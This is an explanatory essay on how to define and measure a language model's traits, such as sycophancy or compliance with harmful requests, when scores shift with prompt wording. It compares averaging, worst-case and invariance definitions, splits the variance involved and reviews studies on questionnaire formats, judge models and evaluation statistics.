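# Mean over prompt variants or invariance: how to define a trait of a language model

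## What does it mean to say that a language model has a trait?

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It builds a reply by using those probabilities to choose one word or fragment at a time. People who develop, use or regulate such models often describe them with words for human character, such as "honest" or "sycophantic" (telling users what they want to hear). These words name *traits*. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, which an observer infers from the model's responses.

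Safety researchers more often speak of a *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Its battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. The distinction also appears in regulation. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code lists both dangerous capabilities and propensities such as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among the sources of systemic risk.

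However, a measured propensity can change when an evaluator rewords the question. The evaluator can then average the results across wordings, report the worst result or the spread, or decline to call the propensity a trait until the measure passes an invariance test. These policies rest on different ideas of what a trait is.

### From a prompt to a score

To measure a trait, an evaluator writes a prompt, samples one or more responses, applies a scoring rule to each and combines the scores into an aggregate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a model that picks the certain sum gives up 5 dollars on average in exchange for certainty. A simple scoring rule would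 count that pick as risk-averse, and the aggregate would be the share of risk-averse picks over many such items.

At every step, the evaluator makes choices that affect the result. One is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the sampled words range beyond the most probable ones. Another is how to score open-ended replies. The scorer is often another language model, and these judge models disagree. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark and found that differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance.

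The choice of prompts also determines what the aggregate estimates, which statisticians call the *estimand*. To turn "the rate at which this model complies with harmful requests" into an estimand, an evaluator must specify which requests to include, how they are worded, and how often each occurs. A *prompt variant* is a rewording or reformatting meant to preserve a prompt's meaning, and the *prompt ensemble* is the set of variants over which the evaluator computes the score. Two evaluators who use different ensembles may report different numbers for the same model even if both calculate correctly.

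### Sampling, rewording and situation

A model draws its words at random, so its replies, and therefore its score, may differ even when the prompt is exactly the same. This variation is called *within-prompt variance*. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 responses to a task about unusual uses for plastic bottles and attributed between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance to repeated sampling. An evaluator who takes a single response per prompt can easily mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem because, as Messing points out, always taking the most probable word hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

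*Between-prompt variance* is the variation between the true average scores of different prompt variants, the averages that an evaluator would find after sampling each variant without end. If Y is the score of one response and v the variant that produced it, the two parts add up to the whole:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | v)] + Var(E[Y | v])

The first term is the within-prompt variance, averaged over variants, and the second is the between-prompt variance. Some benchmarks add a third term for differences in difficulty between test items. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, splits the variation in its scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variability. A cruder method is to measure the within-prompt and between-prompt spreads separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran each question with ten random seeds under one fixed wording, then with 30 wordings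 at temperature zero, and computed a standard deviation for each set.

Then there are real changes of situation: a different person asks, for a different purpose, with something different at stake. Personality psychologists have long had to deal with these, because people behave differently at work and at dinner without ceasing to have a character. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on that literature to write behaviour as

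Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) the response to the situation X, and ε noise. They also describe Whole Trait Theory, on which a trait just is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. Language models show situational variation as well. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 expressed traits, among them fear and surprise, in five deployment contexts, and found no single ranking that held in all five. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale where 1 means an identical order, ran from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

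Harry and Feng's equation has no term for wording. Anyone who applies it to a language model must treat a change of wording either as part of s(X), something the model responds to, or as part of ε, noise. Much of the disagreement over how to define a trait comes from this choice.

### Where rewording ends

"How do I pick a lock?" and "Explain how to pick a lock" look like the same request. "I'm locked out. How do I pick a lock?" adds a reason, and most people would call it a new situation. "How would someone pick a lock?" is harder to classify. It asks for the same information but suggests less strongly that the speaker plans to pick a lock, and a careful locksmith might well answer it differently.

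Researchers use both rules and judgement to decide whether a reworded prompt is equivalent to the original. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), whose scenarios make a model choose whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, had another model rewrite 285 prompts. The instructions required the rewriter to keep the setting, the numbers and the order of the options, and forbade it to add hazards or moral rules. Two judges then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and the task constraints, was in natural English and really changed the wording. They passed 262. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varied framing and incentives separately, so it audited each new wording of a framing to make sure that it didn't mention reward or penalty. Filters like these make a claim of equivalence more credible but also narrower, since a model that behaves consistently across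 the accepted rewrites has done so only under that standard of equivalence.

Other researchers treat some changes as variants of the same prompt even though they arguably alter more than the wording. The 30 "wordings" in the cultural alignment study combine three tones with ten ways of phrasing a persona, but a change of tone can tell a listener something about the speaker. Messing requires prompt variants to measure the same thing and to keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. Yet he counts a different agent harness, the software that supplies a model with its system prompt, tools and working loop, as a prompt variant, and an agent with different tools is arguably in a different situation. *EigenBench* (2025) goes further. It gave five models five personas, including a utilitarian and a corporate one, and found that persona explained 79% of the variance in its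 scores and the underlying model 21%. *EigenBench* interprets the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That may be right, but the 79% does not measure sensitivity to wording, because an instruction to act as a utilitarian is not a paraphrase of a neutral prompt.

Evaluators cannot use the size of an effect to decide whether a new wording is a paraphrase or a change of situation, because then no paraphrase could have a large effect, and the finding that a model is insensitive to wording would be true by definition. *Framing Matters* (2026) comes close to this approach when it uses the rate at which paraphrases flip a model's decision as a baseline of lexical noise. Narration coloured by values flipped decisions more often than paraphrase did, by 21.3 percentage points on average, while more vivid narration added almost nothing. The comparison works because the researchers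 sorted their texts into paraphrases and framings before measuring the effects.

*AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of sycophancy around African-language content, treats wording as part of what the evaluation measures rather than as noise. Assertive framing had an effect of 42.5 percentage points on the models' answers in one family of prompts, 28.5 in another and 20.1 in the third. The paper therefore presents its overall figure of 30.4 points as only an average over those three families. With so few families, the spread does not prove that the models lack a stable tendency, but it does mean that anyone who calls 30.4 the model's sycophancy has to justify doing so.

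### A trait as a consistent score

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give a formal definition that avoids any claim about a model's inner states. They start from pairs (c, r) of a context and a response. A *character trait measure* m is a function from a tuple of such pairs to a score:

m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

For truthfulness, s could be the percentage of questions that a model answers truthfully. A trait, in their terms, is a particular score s on such a measure. Contexts come from an input distribution d, and responses from the model's own distribution p(r | c), so repeated sampling yields a whole distribution of scores. Ward and colleagues then say that a model consistently exhibits a trait ŝ to the extent that the mean squared deviation from it is small:

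MSD(ŝ) = (1/n) Σ (s − ŝ)²

They add this condition because a model that answers at random will sometimes get a given score, and nobody would say it has the trait. The definition sets no threshold, so consistency is a matter of degree.

In one experiment, researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions from a data set on anti-LGBTQ sentiment, computed the percentage of responses that expressed such sentiment, and repeated this 100 times. Of the models they compared, all now old, GPT-4 had the lowest scores and the narrowest distribution. But the average alone can miss changes in consistency. In another experiment, GPT-4's truthfulness became much less consistent when the preceding conversation contained many untruthful answers, although its mean changed little.

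The expected value of the deviation splits into two parts:

E[(s − ŝ)²] = Var(s) + (E[s] − ŝ)²

It is small only if the average score is close to ŝ and the scores cluster around that average. The definition therefore combines an average with a consistency condition. For yes-or-no behaviour the two are not independent, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. With n independent responses and a mean rate μ, the variance of the score is μ(1 − μ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. A model that almost always refuses will look consistent simply because its refusal rate is close to 1.

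Both parts also depend on d. Replacing half the prompts may change the average and the spread, and a model that exhibited the trait consistently may no longer do so. Ward and colleagues reflect this in their wording by speaking of a consistent character only *on* an input distribution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues see the same dependence as a defect of summary scores, which change with a benchmark's mix of situations. They model a propensity as a latent quantity θ, a position on a scale that the evaluator never observes directly but estimates from many responses. Each test item has a band of θ values within which success is likely, so a model can fail by having too little or too much of the tendency. If the bands are right, the estimate should depend less than a summary score does on which items are in the test.

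The latent view separates the trait from the score, so an evaluator can ask whether the score tracks the trait equally well under every wording. The trait need not be a hidden mental state. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying psychology.

### Three models with the same average

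Suppose an evaluator tests three imaginary models on ten wordings of one harmful request, sampling each wording often enough to know each model's true compliance rate on it. Model A complies 10% of the time on every wording. Model B always complies on one wording and never on the other nine. Model C complies 20% of the time on five wordings and never on the other five. Scoring compliance as 1 and refusal as 0 gives the following results.

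| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst case | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Range (percentage points) | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The two variances sum to 0.09 for every model. An evaluator who pools the responses without keeping track of which wording produced each one cannot tell A, B and C apart.

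Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the ranking of the three models depends on what the evaluator puts in each tuple, and the formalism permits all three groupings below. If each tuple holds many responses to a single wording, the mean squared deviation from 10% is practically zero for A, 0.01 for C and 0.09 for B, so A is the most consistent. If each tuple holds one response to each of the ten wordings, B scores exactly 10% every time and has a deviation of zero, against 0.008 for C and 0.009 for A. If each tuple holds responses to ten wordings drawn independently at random, with repeats allowed, all three models have a deviation of 0.009.

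On the averaging definition, a model's trait is its expected score over a stated population of wordings, so A, B and C are all 10% compliant, with a standard error if the evaluator tested only a sample of wordings. On the worst-case definition, the trait is the least desirable score that any wording produces or, in one variant, the range from the lowest score to the highest, and B is by far the most worrying of the three. On the invariance definition, an evaluator can attribute a trait to a model only if its score is stable across wordings. A meets this condition, B does not, and whether C does depends on how much variation the evaluator tolerates.

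Invariance has a weaker and a stronger sense. The weaker, *score invariance*, means that the score stays the same, within a stated margin, across prompt variants. The stronger, *measurement invariance*, means that the relation between the underlying trait and the score is the same across prompt formats, so that equal levels of the trait give equal expected scores. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states that a profile produced by a trait will recur across items, framings and tasks. It also shows why a steady answer may not be enough to establish a trait. A model that picks option B in every gamble can look like a consistent risk-taker if the risky choice is always labelled B. When the labels are swapped, a model that prefers risk switches to option A, but a model with a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one labelled option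 or one end of a scale whatever the question, stays with B.

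## How far do measured traits move when only the wording changes?

The choice between an average, a worst case and an invariance test would matter little if rewording moved trait scores only slightly. Whether a shift is small depends on the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. A quarter-point shift on a five-point scale would not matter much to someone checking whether a model is broadly agreeable, but it could reverse a comparison between two models with similar scores. Some experiments therefore compare the effect of wording with another difference, such as the gap between two personas or two countries.

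### Wording against persona in small models

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wording and persona in 13 small open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two questionnaires designed for people, both using a five-point scale. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Short Dark Triad has 27 on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

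Every prompt assigned the model one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who practises yoga and writes code late at night. The researchers assumed that only the persona should change the answers. They wrote five versions of each of four other features of the prompt: the wording of the persona description, the task instruction, the wording of the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. For example, "Is talkative" became "Has a lot to say" or "Is often chatting", and the options ran from 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e or x1 to x5. Combining these versions gave 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across the five personas.

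Instead of sampling answers, Schwager and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the five options. Every prompt thus yielded a whole distribution, and they compared distributions by their 1-Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the distance is the least work (amount moved times steps travelled) that turns one row into the other. When a rewording moves all of a model's probability from "neutral" to "agree", the distance is 1. When it moves half the probability by one step, the distance is 0.5, and when it moves half by two steps, the distance is 1 again. For a five-point scale the formula is

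W₁(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + |F_P(2) − F_Q(2)| + |F_P(3) − F_Q(3)| + |F_P(4) − F_Q(4)|

where F(k) is the probability of an answer at or below point k.

With the persona held fixed, answers to two supposedly equivalent prompts differed on average by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the Big Five Inventory and by 0.52 to 1.06 on the Short Dark Triad, depending on the model. Larger models answered more consistently in the Llama and Qwen families but less consistently in the Ministral and Gemma families. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item.

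To weigh these effects against the persona, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation each part of the prompt explained. They then defined the *artifact share* as

artifact share = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + p)

where the four w's are the shares of variation explained by the four parts that should not matter, and p is the share explained by the persona. Suppose that, for some item, the instruction explains 8% of the variation, the symbols 7%, the item wording 3%, the persona wording 2% and the persona itself 15%. The artifact share is then 20/35, or 57%. Anything above 50% means that the irrelevant parts together explain more than the persona does. On the Big Five Inventory, most items in most models passed that mark, and some items still passed it in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Short Dark Triad the median item in most models had a share between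 80% and 100%.

These shares depend on the personas as well as on the models. If all five personas would give much the same answer to "Is talkative", p will be small and the artifact share large, however robust the model is. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may carry too little information about the traits. A description that mentions yoga and photography, for example, tells a model little about how to rate an item about psychopathy.

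It is also debatable whether some of the variants mean the same thing. One rewrite of the DIY enthusiast persona turns a habit of putting off financial reviews into "financial struggles". One of the five task instructions contains an example about liking to spend time with others, which might nudge a model towards sociable answers. The loose persona rewrites cannot explain much of the result, since persona wording was among the weaker influences. The instruction could explain more, because instruction wording was among the stronger ones. Replacing the option symbols 1 to 5 with A to E is the clearest case, because it moved the answers substantially without changing the meaning of a question about talkativeness.

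The experiment shows how well a small model holds an assigned role when the format changes. It does not measure the character a frontier model displays without an assigned persona.

### Survey format and cultural values

Larger models show format effects too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all leading models at the time, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the answer options appeared in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text.

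Changes of format frequently moved a model's answers by more than the typical variation between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. This undermines claims such as that a model's values lie closer to Japan's than to Brazil's, which require a format effect well below 0.114. The result is less damaging to other kinds of claim, because national averages hide disagreement within each country. A shift larger than the gap between two countries may still be much smaller than the gap between two people in the same country.

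In a further experiment, the models acted on values instead of stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural leanings, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs on each of six cultural dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side had effects between 0.025 and 0.168. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.015 on acceptance of unequal power and 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation. A request for reasons changes how the model arrives at its rating as well as how the prompt reads, so it is arguably more than a prompt variant. Still, an evaluator could not correct for it by subtracting a constant, because the effect is negligible on one dimension and very large on another.

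Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to state a preference on a four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a fifth, neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons between 11 countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice accounts for much of the apparent bias. However, a model with a weak preference could also choose the neutral option whenever it is available and show its preference only when it is not. The experiment does not establish which scale's answers are closer to how the model would act in a real decision.

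### Reordered and paraphrased questionnaires

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a framework called PERSIST to give the same two personality questionnaires to 25 open models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They presented the items in 250 random orders and used 100 paraphrases of each item. For these tests they set the temperature to zero, so that variation would come from changes in the prompt rather than random sampling. Earlier questions and answers normally stayed in the conversation, so a new order also gave the model a new history.

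Tosato and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each question's ratings across runs. It was lower for larger models, but still above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. Unsuitable questions did not explain this variation, because the ratings varied about as much when they rewrote the items to fit a language model, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

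The figure of 0.3 applies to single questions, but a trait score averages several, about nine per trait in the Big Five Inventory. If a new order moved the nine ratings independently, the trait score would have a standard deviation of only 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If it moved all nine together, the trait score would move by the full 0.3. Judging how unstable a trait score is requires knowing which case is closer to the truth.

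The greater steadiness of large models could also be an artifact of the rating scale, as Tosato and colleagues point out. Large models gave more extreme ratings, high on agreeableness and low on psychopathy, and ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. The same effect makes a model look consistent when it refuses almost every request.

Paraphrasing the questions in addition to reordering them significantly increased variability in models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. Larger models may be more sensitive to small differences in meaning, or smaller models may already vary so much with order that paraphrasing adds little. The sample included only four large models, too few to decide between these explanations. Keeping the conversation history, by contrast, made the four large models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent.

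### Two prompts on nine deployed models

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nine models answered seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, five times in English and five times in Chinese. The questionnaires covered personality, moral values, attitudes to social hierarchy and sadistic impulses. The prompts assigned no human persona and told each model to answer as itself, replying "N/A" where an item had no stable counterpart in an AI system.

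Under a fixed prompt, the profiles were highly reproducible. A classifier trained on four of the five rounds identified which of the nine models had produced a profile in the remaining round with up to about 84% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it still reached up to 78% accuracy in one direction and up to 73% in the other. So the models differ in their responses, and the differences partly survive translation, which is a much larger change than paraphrase.

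The researchers then repeated everything with a second prompt that changed only the opening sentences. For instance, "You are now completing" a questionnaire became "Please complete the following" questionnaire, while the rules about answering as an AI stayed identical. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed relatively little. Other models shifted more, sometimes in only one of the two languages. Ratings of moral values changed most, while ratings of social dominance and sadistic impulses were comparatively stable. The rewording also changed how often models declined to answer, and these changes only partly matched the changes in ratings. Shao and colleagues describe the profiles as "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant".

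It is hard to say how much of this came from the wording. The first prompt ran in April 2026 and the second in June, and a provider may have changed a model in between. The measure of sensitivity, the average absolute difference between matching scores under the two prompts, also includes sampling noise. Absolute differences cannot cancel out, so if a model's answers vary from run to run, the average will exceed zero even when the rewording has no effect. The measure therefore mixes the within-prompt and between-prompt variance that the earlier decomposition separates. GPT-5.4 was among the most repeatable models under a fixed prompt, so it would have looked less sensitive than the others even if the rewording had affected all nine equally. Two prompts are also too few to show how widely scores would spread over all reasonable wordings.

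### From questionnaires to behaviour

Safety evaluators mostly want to know what a model does rather than how it answers questions about itself, but there is less evidence on how rewording affects behavior. In a five-day training project in 2026, participants tested 14 models on 26 variations of their base prompts in evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The variations ranged from typing errors and formatting to changes of tone and framing. So that they could sample repeatedly, the participants used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

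The results were noisy. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and deeper changes to the prompt did not reliably have larger effects than superficial ones. But almost every model's sycophancy scores changed more when the prompt was changed than when the same prompt was rerun, which suggests some real effect. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised sycophancy scores most consistently, especially in the weakest models, but that change arguably creates a new situation, like the request about how "someone" would pick a lock. Three base prompts are also too few to tell whether the pattern holds for sycophancy in general or only for those prompts.

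### Rigid scoring as a cause

Some of the apparent sensitivity may come from the scoring rule rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. They suspected two common scoring methods, rigid answer matching and log-likelihood scoring. Rigid answer matching marks a reply wrong unless it contains the expected answer in an expected form. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores what the model would write. If a template leads the model to start its reply with "The correct answer is", the probability of a bare "B" at the start of the reply may be a poor guide to the answer the model would have given.

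On one multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Hua and colleagues then gave another language model the question, the correct answer and Gemma-2's written answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched. With this method, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order. The last column comes from human annotators, who checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates.

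| Multiple-choice test | Rank correlation, log-likelihood scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The first row supports the claim that scoring had exaggerated the problem. In the last row, however, rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, still varied considerably when a model judged the answers, and for almost half the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers flip, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. Someone who only needs an accuracy figure can ignore these flips, but they matter to anyone who treats each answer as a sign of a disposition.

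For traits, this explanation applies most directly to the results of Schwager and colleagues, who read the models' answers from the probabilities of the option symbols. Most of their models put between 10% and 15% of the probability on words that were not answer options, and two put more than 30% there. Schwager and colleagues rescaled the remainder to add up to one. Yet Qwen3-8B put almost all its probability on valid options and still shifted by 0.63 steps between equivalent prompts, so stray probability cannot fully explain the shifts. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether the artifacts would be as large with sampled answers.

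The explanation fits the other questionnaire studies less well, since their models wrote out their answers. A judge can recognise that "B" and "the second option" are the same reply, but if a model rates its own talkativeness as 4 under one wording and 2 under another, no answer has been misread. Personality items also have no correct answer for the judge to check against. For open-ended behaviour such as flattery or evasion, the judge has to apply a description of the trait, which is itself a prompt whose wording can vary.

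### Judges and the wording of their instructions

Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model on one benchmark and got almost the same results, but they did not vary the judge's instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) varied them on a large scale in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They produced four paraphrases of each of a set of established instructions for judging dialogue, answers to questions, summaries and other text. For example, "Is the response understandable?" was reworded to use the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers confirmed that the versions set the same task. Five judge models then scored material from 12 data sets using each original instruction and its four paraphrases.

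The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When a judge repeatedly scored the same material with one fixed wording and a temperature close to zero, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the main results table, though the figure in the paper's text is 0.24. Human annotators who worked from the same set of wordings reached 0.80. Judges were most consistent when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when they rated the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). Ordinary sampling can reduce agreement by a similar amount, since kappa fell to 0.39 when the wording was fixed and the temperature was raised to 0.7.

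The effect on conclusions depended on the task. When judges graded the correctness of answers to reading questions, 43.3% of models' positions in the ranking changed between one wording and another, and one model ranked anywhere from first to fourth. On one set of everyday dialogues, no positions changed. Correlation with human scores also changed little, and on three data sets the best wording raised it by at most 0.02 over the original. The scores of individual replies can therefore change a great deal while their overall correlation with human judgement barely changes.

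Agreement also depended on the form of the verdict. On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording agreed with the consensus of the five in 94.7% of cases. On graded scales, it agreed in only 44%, partly because no score had a majority in 41% of cases. An evaluation that asks whether a model complied or refused may therefore be more reliable than one that grades sycophancy from 1 to 10. This inference is tentative, because Subasic and colleagues did not test judges of safety or character traits.

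These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues. One team reworded the questions put to the tested model and kept the judge's instructions fixed, while the other reworded the judge's instructions. Together, the results suggest that varying only the tested model's prompts can hide how much the scores depend on the judge's instructions. Suppose an evaluator tests a model's honesty under 50 wordings and sends all the replies to a judge with one fixed definition of honesty. The 50 scores may lie close together, yet a different definition, which the evaluator never tried, could raise or lower all of them.

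### What is known about frontier models

The most capable models named in these trait experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and developers have since released stronger ones. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two closely similar prompts, and GPT-5.4's profile changed relatively little. The evidence on Claude Opus 4.1 covers only question order. When Tosato and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in the two Claude models, ratings varied more across question orders, as they did in the open models tested the same way. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so the extra variation may come partly from sampling, because a model that writes a different chain of reasoning each time has more chances to reach a different rating.

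Khan and colleagues found format effects in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of 2024 and early 2025, but this doesn't show how large the effects are now. The trend with model size doesn't show it either, because in PERSIST ratings became steadier in larger models while paraphrasing began to add variation. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 as judges and infer that sensitivity to wording persists. But they report how far the two models agree with each other, which doesn't measure sensitivity, since two judges could agree closely while both change their scores with the wording, or disagree while neither does.

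The between-prompt variance in a frontier model's default honesty or sycophancy remains uncertain, particularly with reasoning switched on. Schwager and colleagues note that their design needs only a distribution of answers for each prompt, which repeated sampling can supply even when a provider keeps a model's probabilities private. Cost is one obstacle to doing this. Taking ten samples for each of the 3,125 prompts per item would require 1,375,000 responses from a single model to cover the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory.

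## What does an average over prompt variants measure?

Few evaluators can run thousands of prompts for each question. More often they write a few wordings, run each several times and average the scores. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing models on programming tasks, for example, uses several prompts per task and reports the mean. Under the averaging definition, that mean estimates the trait, and the variation around it counts as error.

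The estimand is the model's expected score over a stated population of prompts. If p(v) is the weight of variant v in that population, then

μ = Σ p(v) · E[Y | v]

where E[Y | v] is the model's true average score on variant v and the sum runs over every variant in the population. The model determines E[Y | v], but the evaluator chooses p(v). Ten equally important wordings each get a weight of 1/10. An evaluator who cares about the users of a deployed chatbot could instead weight each wording by how often users phrase the request that way.

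### The standard error

Suppose the evaluator draws J wordings at random from the population and runs each one K times. The average for a single wording can miss μ because the wording is unusual or because the K responses were unlucky. Its variance is therefore the between-prompt variance plus the within-prompt variance divided by K. Averaging over J independent wordings divides both parts by J:

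Var(average) = between-prompt variance / J + within-prompt variance / (J × K)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose an imaginary model A complies with a harmful request 10% of the time on every wording, while model B always complies on one wording in ten and never on the rest. With J = 10 and K = 100, the variance for A is 0/10 + 0.09/1,000 = 0.00009, so the standard error is about 0.0095, or one percentage point. For B, the variance is 0.09/10 + 0/1,000 = 0.009, and the standard error is about 0.095, ten times as large, even though both evaluations used 1,000 responses. The table adds model C, which complies 20% of the time on half the wordings and never on the other half.

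| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random wordings, 100 runs each | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.033 |
| 100 random wordings, 10 runs each | 0.0095 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 10 random wordings, 10,000 runs each | 0.00095 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| The only 10 wordings of interest, 100 runs each | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0089 |

Running each wording more times does not reduce the B term. According to the formula, the best use of a fixed number of responses is to collect one response to each of as many wordings as possible. However, an evaluator needs at least two responses to some of the wordings to tell the two kinds of variance apart.

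In the last row, B's standard error is zero because the evaluator has tested all ten wordings in the population and B responds to each one the same way every time. Repeating the evaluation would give exactly 10% again. If 20 wordings matter instead, and the evaluator tests ten of them at random, the between-prompt term is multiplied by 10/19, and B's standard error is about 0.069.

The zero is correct only if the evaluator's claim is limited to those ten wordings. If they are a sample from a large population in which one wording in ten makes B comply, the chance that a sample of ten contains no such wording is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. About a third of evaluators would then see no compliance and no variation between wordings, so they would report a compliance rate of 0% with an estimated standard error of zero.

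*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, says in its summary, *New Report*, that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

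Collecting more data can make matters worse when an evaluator ignores the variation between judges and prompt wordings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's choices between pairs of replies. Messing used language models as the judges instead, and simulated intervals for how often one model beats another. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings of their instructions. A 95% interval should contain its target in 95% of repetitions. Intervals based on one judge and one wording came reasonably close to that with 100 comparisons per model, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording, which differed from the average. Messing's corrected intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time. With large samples they were wider than this target required, because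 they also allowed for new judges and new wordings.

Cached responses can make the within-prompt variance look close to zero. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated requests to judge models through a commercial gateway and at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, because the gateway had stored the first answer and returned copies of it.

### Splitting the variance among prompts, items, judges and models

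Evaluations usually involve many test items, and sometimes several judges, as well as different wordings. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a method for such cases, generalizability theory, in 1972. While classical test theory combines all measurement error into a single term, generalizability theory divides it among sources such as raters, items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The evaluator first runs a generalizability study, or G study, which varies these sources together and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study, or D study, then uses the estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

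Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' replies cross safety lines in 12 categories of hazard. With N items, J wordings, M judges and K repeats, and leaving aside temperature and some residual error, the variance of the overall score is

item/N + wording/J + judge/M + (item × wording)/(NJ) + (item × judge)/(NM) + (wording × judge)/(JM) + repeat/(NJMK)

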